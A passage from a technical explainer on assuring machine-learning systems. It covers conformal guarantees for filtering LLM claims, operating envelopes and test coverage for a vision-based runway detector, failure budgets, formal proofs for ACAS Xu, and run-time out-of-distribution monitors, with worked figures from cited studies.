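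Rubashevskii and colleagues also trained a small model to adjust the threshold based on the question's wording. This brought every topic to between 78% and 81% without topic labels, but the formal guarantee still covers only the overall average.

### When the questions or the model change

Calibration questions and future questions are no longer exchangeable after a distribution shift. Suppose visa questions, which the travel assistant often gets wrong, rise from 10% to 40% of the total. The share of fully correct answers will then fall below the target.

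If the developer knows the new mix, weighting the answers in the calibration set can correct for it. Each visa answer would count four times as much as before (40/10) and each of the others two-thirds as much (60/90). *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a guarantee for this kind of shift. The guarantee requires that questions and correct answers within each group stay as they were. If the visa rules themselves changed, weighting would not help, and the developer would have to label new answers.

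A new model can break the guarantee even when the questions stay the same. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of correct answers often fell below the target, most clearly in maths. They conclude that developers must calibrate with the same models they will use in practice, so updating the model requires new labels.

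The researchers also replaced up to half of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. When they added the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set, the method met its target again but left many more answers blank.

### Who decides what is false

The guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are. When Chen and colleagues asked two graduate students to label 200 claims from biographies, the students agreed on only 73% of them. The small OpenAI model that did the main labelling agreed with each student about 77% of the time. That makes it about as good as one student, but a client might reasonably want a stricter standard. If 1 in 20 of the answers that the labellers passed contains a false claim, a 90% guarantee is really a guarantee of about 85%.

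Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check its own medical claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had written. Their guarantee is therefore about agreement with those references, which may differ from medical fact.

Another weak point is the step that joins the remaining claims into readable text. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this step neither adds nor removes a claim, but a language model performs it and could introduce a new error. They suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can check the text against it.

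### Limiting other kinds of loss

So far, one false claim in an answer has counted as much as ten. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalises the method to other measures of loss. A client could, for example, limit the number of remaining false claims as a share of all claims in the original answer. In a hospital summary, a wrong drug dose could count for more than a wrong ward number.

The developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

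(n × average loss in the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest loss one answer can have. With 199 labelled answers, B = 1 and a limit of 5%, the average loss in the calibration set can be at most 9/199, or about 4.5%. The expected loss on the next answer is then at most 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where each answer's loss is 0 or 1.

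The loss must never rise as the filter becomes stricter. This rules out the share of false claims among those that remain, a measure that many clients would ask for. Suppose an answer has four claims and the only false one has the highest score. As the filter removes the three true claims, the share of false ones rises from 25% to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the method can miss its target almost completely with losses that can rise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but the filter may remove more claims than it needs to. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses that can rise, provided that one extra labelled case makes little difference to the result.

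### What a developer could promise

A developer who sells the travel assistant could truthfully write something like this:

> We drew 500 questions at random from those your staff asked between March and May, and two of your specialists labelled every claim in our answers. We used these labels to set a filter that withholds uncertain claims. Our method ensures that, on average, at least 90% of responses to such questions contain no claims your specialists would call false. When the filter leaves a response blank, we pass the question to your staff and count the response towards the 90%. In a separate test on new questions, we passed 12% to your staff. Of 300 answers we delivered, 24 contained a false claim, so we are 95% confident that the true rate for delivered answers is below 12%. These figures apply to version 2.1 and your current mix of questions. They may not hold for each topic, and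 they do not cover information that the filter leaves out.

The separate test matters because it measures the error rate of this particular filter on the answers people receive. The promise would still need a remedy in case it is broken.

Researchers usually report how many claims the filter removed, so the number of cases that would go to people is harder to estimate in general. That number depends on what the client does with shortened answers. Staff would have had to review nearly all of Gemma-3's answers if they checked every one that had lost a claim, but far fewer if they handled only the blank ones.

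For a system that either delivers a whole answer or passes the case on, it is possible to calculate a minimum. If a share b of its answers are correct, and the client wants a share 1 − α of delivered answers to be correct, then even perfect confidence scores would leave this share for people:

1 − b / (1 − α)

With the 2024 results for GPT-4, that comes to about 16% of search questions, 17% of maths problems and more than 60% of biographies.

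Real confidence scores don't perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones, so a filter that uses them may withhold both. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the client wants 99% of delivered answers to be correct. With perfect scores, the system would need to withhold only 91 answers, about 9% of the total, all of them wrong. If the filter has to withhold 200 correct answers to catch 93 of the 100 wrong ones, people will have to handle 293 cases, and 7 of the 707 delivered answers will be wrong.

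A developer can reduce this work by improving either the confidence scores or the answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that when training a model to abstain seems to help, most of the gain comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. If the system in this example answered 97% of questions correctly, the minimum would fall from 9% to 2%.

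## Runway detection and the specification of an operating envelope

A conformal guarantee covers future cases that resemble the calibration cases, but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular case does. Pilots need to know whether their case is covered before they start an approach, so aviation engineers write the operating envelope as a list of measurable conditions. The developer then has to show that the evidence covers all of them.

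Vision-based landing is a useful example because researchers have published an operating envelope for it and compared a dataset against it. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the runway, and software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-stage design. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry converts the corners into a position. The researchers, several of whom work for Airbus, think such a system could help if airliners one day fly with a single pilot, who may not manage every task during a landing.

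### Writing the envelope

The table below shows a small envelope for the runway detector. Cappi and colleagues set the runway conditions and, using aeronautical standards, the first six ranges. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reused this envelope for its own detector and added the limits on light and weather. The camera limits are illustrative.

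| Condition | Inside the envelope |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways path angle | Within 4° of the centreline |
| Roll | Within 10° of level |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | Within 10° of the runway's heading |
| Runway | Striped markings at the start, whole runway in view, only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching |
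| Light | Clear daylight |
| Weather | No fog or rain |
| Camera | Clean lens, blur and noise below set limits |

"Clear daylight" still needs a numerical definition, such as a minimum height of the sun above the horizon. Without one, the developer and the client could disagree about whether a landing at dusk counts.

The network receives only pixels, so engineers also have to translate these conditions into properties of the image. For example, a runway 45 metres wide appears about 14 pixels wide from 3 nautical miles away if the camera has a 60° field of view and produces images 2,000 pixels across. A limit on weather becomes a range of contrast and brightness. The developer can then check each image in a dataset against the envelope.

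Ranges that each look sensible can conflict. The aiming point is 300 metres past the start of the runway, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from it has already crossed the start. A forward-facing camera can't have the whole runway in view at that point, so the envelope's requirement that the whole runway be visible, taken literally, rules out the shortest distances in its range.

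Cappi and colleagues point out that an operating envelope can't be limited to normal conditions, because the system must behave safely in every situation its designers can foresee. Camera faults are foreseeable. If a developer required a perfect camera, the guarantee would not cover any landing with a dirty lens. It is more useful to state how much blur the detector tolerates and what it does when the blur exceeds that limit.

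A client should compare the envelope with its own flights. Suppose 60% of an airline's landings are in daylight, 80% of those are in clear weather, and 70% of those are on runways that meet the conditions. The guarantee would then cover about a third of its landings (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The single-runway condition excludes many approaches to large airports, where parallel runways are common. *LARD 2.0* (2026) presents a new version of the landing dataset that Cappi and colleagues used. It extends the envelope to airports with several runways but narrows the range of approach paths.

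The developer also has to specify what happens outside the envelope, including how to detect that the aircraft has left it and who or what will take over in time. At 140 knots, an aircraft 3 nautical miles from the aiming point reaches it in 77 seconds, which leaves time to abandon the landing. At 0.08 nautical miles, only two seconds remain. Handing control to the pilot is also least convincing as a fallback in the single-pilot cockpit the system is meant for, because it is installed in case the pilot is overloaded.

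### Covering the combinations

The envelope has ten conditions. If engineers divide each into five bins, such as five bands of distance and five levels of blur, the number of combinations is:

5^10 = 9,765,625

The developer would need nearly 10 million images to put one in each cell. One success per cell is weak evidence, and showing that the failure rate in each cell is below 1% would take about 300 images per cell, or about 2.9 billion in total. Using ten bins per condition would produce 10 billion cells.

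A developer could settle for covering every pair of conditions. The 45 pairs have 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, and each image covers 45 of these combinations. But these tests could miss a failure that occurs only when a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach coincide.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose removing the combinations of values that can't matter before counting the rest. They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They described each encounter by the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these five variables into bins gave 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 cells, or about 55 million.

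They first cut this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by leaving out the previous advice. They then used physics. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, and the researchers count a height difference of under 100 feet as a near collision, so the largest height difference that still matters is:

100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × time remaining

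With ten seconds left, this comes to about 630 feet, and the researchers dropped any cell with a larger difference. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 cells.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6%. Before the physics-based cuts, the data had covered 6,455 cells, so more than two-thirds of the cells it reached didn't matter. A large dataset can evidently be very repetitive, although the researchers had not designed these simulations for coverage.

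The cuts based on physics are easy to defend if the other aircraft does fly level. The first cut removed 99.7% of the cells but is harder to defend, because other aircraft do climb and descend. A guarantee based on these tests would have to exclude encounters with climbing or descending aircraft. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and stress that covering a cell means only that somebody tested the system there, not that it behaved correctly.

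For landing, Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in the original LARD dataset, which Cappi and colleagues had used to illustrate their envelope. Only 7,868, or 64%, fell within the six ranges for position and attitude. The researchers couldn't check the limits on light and weather this way because the dataset doesn't record either.

They removed the other images and trained on 6,410 of the rest, which showed only 22 runways. They kept all the images of each runway in the same part of the data because pictures of the same runway are so similar. A client who wants to know whether the detector will work at new airports should therefore count runways rather than images. The test set had 79 new runways. Even if these were a random sample and the detector had worked perfectly on all of them, it could still fail at up to about 4% of runways, by the rule of three.

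### Gaps in the data and gaps in the model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a diagram to distinguish the places where a learned system can fail. A large area represents everything that could happen in the world. The operating envelope is a region inside that area, and the part of the envelope that the model has learned is a smaller region inside the envelope. This smallest region has holes where the model fails despite having had suitable training data.

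The researchers give examples from a model that reads traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the model's operating envelope. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not learn the sign because few training images show it. The model may also miss a sign because its developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but left that sign unlearned.

If snow hides the runway markings, the landing is outside the detector's envelope, and the system should hand over control. A pale desert runway may meet every condition in the table, but if nearly all the training images show dark asphalt in green fields, the developer needs to collect more data. If the detector misses a runway much like hundreds in its training set, more images of the same kind may not help, and the developer may have to change the model or how it was trained.

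The first problem is the easiest to detect in flight, because the aircraft's other instruments can measure its distance and angle. The last is the hardest, because neither the conditions nor the image looks unusual. An envelope alone therefore can't prevent the system's mistakes, but it does define where the developer has to look for them.

### European guidance and the unfinished standard

In guidance quoted by Stefani and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show that their test data cover the whole envelope "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not specify what level is necessary. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, likewise finds that EASA requires developers to define an envelope but gives them no further guidance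 on how to do so.

The guidance is a concept paper. Its second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds "advanced automation", in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention. A runway detector could fall into any of these classes, depending on whether it advises the pilot, lands the aircraft under supervision or lands it alone.

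Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

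Industry is writing a more detailed standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. It is doing so through EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the US. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The two bodies released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The working group plans to publish supporting documents, including worked use cases, by the end of June 2027.

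An airline therefore can't yet ask a supplier to certify a runway detector against a finished European rule for learned systems. But it can ask the supplier the questions that EASA suggests to other aviation authorities, such as what the system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the system. A software tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks everything it produces. This makes sense for a tool that helps engineers draft documents, but a pilot has little chance to check a position during the last seconds of a landing.

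### Turning the envelope into an argument

A list of conditions and a set of test results do not by themselves show that a system is safe enough. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for connecting the two. Developers use it to build a safety case for the learned component in six stages, which cover the component's role in the larger system, its safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. At each stage, they state a claim and attach the evidence for it.

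For the runway detector, the system-level requirement might be that the aircraft never follows a wrong position. The component-level requirement has to define a wrong box. Dario and colleagues divide the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, and accept the prediction if the result is at least 0.7, where most applications require only 0.5. The developer then argues that the data cover the envelope and that the trained model meets the requirement on images kept out of training. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, add that independent testers should do the verification and that the developer should keep checking the safety case's assumptions after deployment.

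AMLAS gives the argument a structure that a client can inspect, which makes a missing claim easier to notice than in a folder of test reports. But following AMLAS doesn't strengthen weak evidence, and a developer could complete all six stages with only 22 runways in the training set.

To get a failure rate out of the argument, the developer has to combine the results from different conditions. Dong and colleagues, whose method the first section introduced, divide the inputs into small cells and weight each by the operational profile:

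overall failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of use × failure rate in the cell)

Suppose the detector fails on 0.01% of approaches in clear air, 0.1% in haze and 5% with a low sun ahead. An airline that meets these conditions on 90%, 9% and 1% of its approaches has an overall failure rate of about 0.07%, and nearly three-quarters of those failures happen with a low sun ahead. Another airline that flies many evening flights into west-facing runways, and meets a low sun on 10% of its approaches, has a failure rate of more than 0.5%.

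The formula also shows how untested cells limit the failure rate a developer can promise. If 2% of an airline's approaches fall in cells without data, and the developer makes no assumptions about those cells, all of those approaches might fail. The developer can't promise a failure rate below 2%, however good the results are in the other cells.

Weighting by use directs tests to common conditions and gives the best estimate of how often the system will fail. EASA instead demands completeness, and Stefani and colleagues require a test in every relevant cell, however rarely its conditions occur. An insurer would mostly care about the weighted average, but a passenger on an evening flight needs the detector to work when the sun is low.

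In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the envelope into situations, such as rain at night, and maintain a separate estimate for each. They then combine the estimates into an overall one, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. They suggest collecting the data in "shadow mode", in which the learned component runs but doesn't control anything.

They tested the method on a network that detects people in photographs taken from cars. In its simplest form, the estimate for a situation with r successes in n cases is:

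(r + 1) / (n + 2)

| Situation | People found | People present | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 25% |

The pooled figure of 65% is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk, even though it rests on nearly 25,000 cases. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy situation as one where the uncertainty is high and testers should collect more data. If the 22 foggy cases were independent, they would support the stronger conclusion that the detector is worse there, because its true detection rate would very likely be below 46%. But several people can appear in one photograph, so the 22 cases may come from only a few scenes.

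The estimates need careful reading when they rest on very few cases. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The formula still gives a detection rate of 33% for this situation, almost entirely because of the method's starting assumption. Herd and colleagues therefore report the uncertainty next to each estimate, and a client should ask for the number of cases as well.

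The method also depends on sorting cases into the right situation. When the researchers deliberately filed some clear-weather results under fog, the estimate for fog rose. Even a small share of misfiled results had a visible effect because there was so little real data. The same could happen to an airline whose records describe a hazy approach as clear.

### Dividing the failure budget

The target for the runway detector has to come from the limit for the whole aircraft, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit follows from regulators' requirement that no such failure be expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that operating life at 100 million to a billion flights. Engineers divide the limit among the aircraft's systems, then among each system's components. Cappi and colleagues leave this step out of their example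 and call it non-trivial.

Suppose the engineers require that position errors from the vision system cause at most one crash in a billion landings. If nothing else on the aircraft could catch an error, the vision system would have to be that reliable, and showing this by testing would take about 3 billion landings without a failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby object to relying on tests to show that a system meets such targets unless engineers also have strong reasons to think the design has no faults. If they do, about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing may be enough for the first year of service, when few aircraft have the system, and each year of safe operation then helps justify the next. This reasoning may not apply to a neural network.

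Their answer is to put the burden on the system's architecture. A simpler, conventionally engineered component guards the learned one, so the safety of the whole depends much less on the network. For landing, a guard could compare the camera's position with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and break off the approach if they disagree. If the guard misses at most 1 wrong position in 100,000, the vision system may produce a wrong position in 1 landing in 10,000:

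1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in a billion

The engineers can now test whether the vision system stays within its share of the failure budget, which would need about 30,000 landings with no wrong position. They might then allow 4 failures per 100,000 landings for the box-drawing network, 4 for the corner-finding stage and 2 for the geometry.

The multiplication assumes that the guard is no more likely to fail when the vision system makes an error. Suppose 1% of the vision system's errors have a cause that also disables the guard, such as a wrong runway position in a database that both use. Wrong positions would then get past the guard in at least 1 landing in a million, which is 1,000 times the budget. Engineers therefore have to examine shared causes, which requires the understanding of the design that Bloomfield and Rushby consider essential.

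They also concede that many guards need to perceive the world, and may need machine learning to do so. A self-driving car has few other ways to detect a pedestrian in front of it. An aircraft near a surveyed runway can check its camera against its other instruments, as long as they work. But if an airline wants vision-based landing as a backup for lost satellite signals, it can't rely on those signals to check the camera. The developer would need another independent source, or much stronger evidence about the network itself.

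### What a proof covers

Formal proof can provide strong evidence because it covers every input in a range. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises drones to turn left or right. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes.

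Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that proves properties of such networks. Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which a computer can check exactly. There are 2^300 ways to do this, far too many to try in turn. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property and fixes a unit's state only when necessary. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input in the range.

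One property that Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the networks is that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The proof covers the whole range, which tests could only have sampled. For some other properties, the program found inputs that violated them, which gives the developer an exact case to fix.

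Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of these, since each turn changes the situation in which the network gives its next advice. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole series. They divided the possible positions into small cells, started from collisions and worked backwards to see whether an encounter that began safely could lead to one. When they couldn't rule this out, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters in which aircraft following the original networks' advice would collide.

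Their assumptions favoured the system, since the sensors were perfect, the drone followed the advice at once, and the other aircraft flew straight. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. It also doesn't contradict the 2017 proofs, because a network can never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and still recommend a series of turns that ends in a collision.

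Proving something useful about a runway detector is harder than it is for ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu takes five physical quantities as input, so engineers can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles. An image has millions of pixels, and nobody can write a formula for which of them show a runway. Engineers can try to prove that making a particular image slightly brighter or darker moves the predicted box by no more than a few pixels. But this would not prove that the box is around the runway, since the same proof could hold for a box around a taxiway.

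## Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can protect a guarantee with a run-time monitor, a component that checks a learned system's inputs, internal signals or outputs while the system operates. When a check fails, the monitor rejects the result and triggers a fallback, such as handing control to the pilot. The image-quality check in the eye-screening system is a simple example.

### Leaving the envelope, unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

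A monitor can check whether the system has left its operating envelope, whether the input is unlike the training data, or whether the output is wrong. People often confuse these checks. An aircraft 3.5 nautical miles from the runway is outside the envelope described in the last section, but the image may look much like the training images, and the detector may find the runway. The detector can also draw its box around a taxiway in an ordinary image.

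In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how hard it is to define "unlike the training data". They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and made the test images brighter in steps. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. No step clearly marks the point where the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for every wrong one at the first step.

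The third target is easier to define. Guérin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, which a tester can check on any labelled case. Whether an input is out of scope depends on the model, so a client who receives a new version of the model also needs new tests of the monitor.

### Flight tests of an envelope monitor

An envelope monitor is the simplest type to build, because it mostly compares sensor readings with fixed limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A small six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, and mannequins stood in for people on the landing site. A neural network searched the drone's camera images for them.

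The envelope allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts of up to 10 degrees. The team flew twelve times in October 2022 and deliberately broke these limits on some flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, of which the team labelled a random 587.

| Images | Share of detections that were right | Share of mannequins found |
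|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the envelope only | 96% | 87% |

The limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, although the gap was partly due to some flights going far outside the envelope. Inside the envelope, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins. A perfect envelope monitor would not catch those errors, so the developer would have to measure them separately.

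The researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. In their design, a warning light comes on and the pilot decides what to do. The flights showed that the envelope predicts accuracy, but they did not test whether a fallback would work in time.

Torens and colleagues also quote EASA guidance that inputs should be monitored "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", so checking sensor limits alone would not be enough. Their second monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied its grey levels are) and amount of edges. To imitate a camera fault, they put three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight. The first three measures hardly changed. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values would have caught the fault. The team tried only one strength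 of blur, and a weaker blur might be harder to detect.

### How OOD methods score an input

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) methods calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The oldest common method for neural networks uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

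probability of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value triggers an alarm. The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps their overall level:

energy score = ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 10, 7 and 6 for one image and 4, 1 and 0 for another. The maximum softmax probability is 94% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The energy scores are 10.1 and 4.1. If familiar images usually score around 10, the second image looks suspicious.

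Distance methods use the network's features, which are the numbers it calculates just before it chooses a class. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features f are from the average μ_c of the nearest class c:

squared distance = smallest value over all classes of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If a class has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, an input at 65 scores 9. Nearest-neighbour methods instead measure the distance to the closest training examples, which avoids assuming that each class forms one compact cluster.

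Density methods train a separate model to estimate p(x), the probability density of an input x under the training data, and flag inputs with low density. Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an input and rebuild it. They score each input by the squared difference between it and the rebuilt version, assuming that the network will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

SafeML compares the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If three training images have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and three new ones have 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the distance is 0.1. To judge whether that is unusual, the software draws B random samples and calculates:

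p-value = (number of random samples with a distance at least as large as the new data's) / B

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) use this test in a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that read traffic signs. They test the red, green and blue channels separately and treat the sign reader as unreliable if any p-value is 0.01 or lower. With three tests at 1% each, up to about 3% of checks would trigger an alarm by chance even if the inputs had not changed. They combine the result with speed, distance and sensor quality in a larger model. If the sign reader is judged unreliable, the vehicles switch to a simpler form of cruise control.

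Testing a batch of inputs together can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one of them, such as a slight darkening across a thousand images. But collecting a batch takes time, so this method suits a monthly check on invoices better than the last seconds of an aircraft landing.

### Three monitors on one landing system

Dario and colleagues, whose runway detector the last section described, put three monitors in sequence:

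- The envelope monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check the six geometric limits, but not light or weather.
- The OOD monitor used the same four image measures as the DLR team and rejected an image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
- The error monitor looked at the detector's internal signals. The researchers recorded these signals for correct detections in training, grouped them and drew the smallest box around each group. At run time, the monitor rejected a detection whose signals fell outside every box.

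The researchers tested the monitors on the 2,212 synthetic images in the test set. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough. Each metric is a share of all the images. The safety gain counts wrong results that the monitor stops, the residual hazard counts wrong results that it lets through, and the availability cost counts correct results that it rejects. The table gives these metrics per 1,000 images. Its last column, calculated from them, gives the error rate among the results that the system would use.

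| Monitors | Wrong, stopped | Wrong, let through | Correct, rejected | Error rate of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Error | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Envelope and error | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they stop nearly half of the wrong results. But they also reject 408 of every 1,000 images, and rejecting that many at random would stop about 82 wrong results, only 15 fewer than the monitors do. The error rate of the accepted results therefore hardly improves. Only the error monitor was clearly better than rejecting the same number of images at random, stopping about twice as many wrong results.

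The envelope monitor's result was weak because images outside the geometric limits were barely harder for the detector than images inside them. At DLR, leaving the envelope mattered much more, probably because some flights went far beyond it. An envelope monitor can still be worth having when it stops few errors, because it shows the client when the developer's promise applies. How often it would interrupt real landings depends on how often aircraft leave the limits.

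In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three strengths. The envelope monitor could not detect the corruption, because the aircraft's position had not changed. This table shows four of the fifteen cases, again per 1,000 images.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD monitor: wrong stopped | OOD monitor: correct rejected | Error monitor: wrong stopped | Error monitor: correct rejected |
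|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightness | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
| Strong noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |
| Strong fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |

The OOD monitor rejected every image with strong brightness or strong noise, which is a sensible response to a broken camera. In fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. These rejections were still correct under the guarantee because the envelope excludes fog.

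Medium frosted blur is the most worrying case. It nearly doubled the detector's errors, but the OOD monitor rejected about 19% of the images, the same share as without blur. The four measures evidently did not detect this kind of damage, even though one of them easily detected the tape in the DLR test. A client should therefore ask for separate results for each kind of fault.

The error monitor did worst on noise, where it stopped only 47 of 816 wrong results. It relies on signals from inside the detector, and the noise disturbs those signals too. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out corrupted images first and using the error monitor on the rest. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

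### Why most alarms can be false

Rare events make false alarms a problem even for a much better monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

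Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are right. The arithmetic is the same as for the sepsis alerts, but unfamiliar inputs may be far rarer than sepsis. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The monitor reduces the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. Whether this is worth 4,995 false alarms depends on the fallback. Having a clerk check 5% of invoices is cheap, but abandoning 5% of landings would be unacceptable. A monitor that checks a new image every second during the 77 seconds of an approach from 3 nautical miles would have a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm if its errors were independent (1 − 0.95^77). Errors on successive images tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but engineers would probably still require several alarms in a row before acting,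 which would leave the pilot less time to take over.

The threshold determines this trade-off, but researchers often leave it out of their evaluations. They usually report AUROC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not help anyone find it. A developer has to choose the threshold before knowing what unfamiliar inputs the system will meet.

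Dang and colleagues compared ways of choosing the threshold at which a monitor rejects an input, using familiar data alone or adding examples of the expected problem, other problems or both. They ran 864 experiments on image classifiers. In 116 of them, a standard procedure for picking the best threshold produced a monitor that rejected every test image. The tuning data often contained far more cases of one kind than the other, and rejecting everything could score well on the chosen measure. Dang and colleagues then tried balancing the data and using a different measure.

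### Confident answers about unfamiliar images

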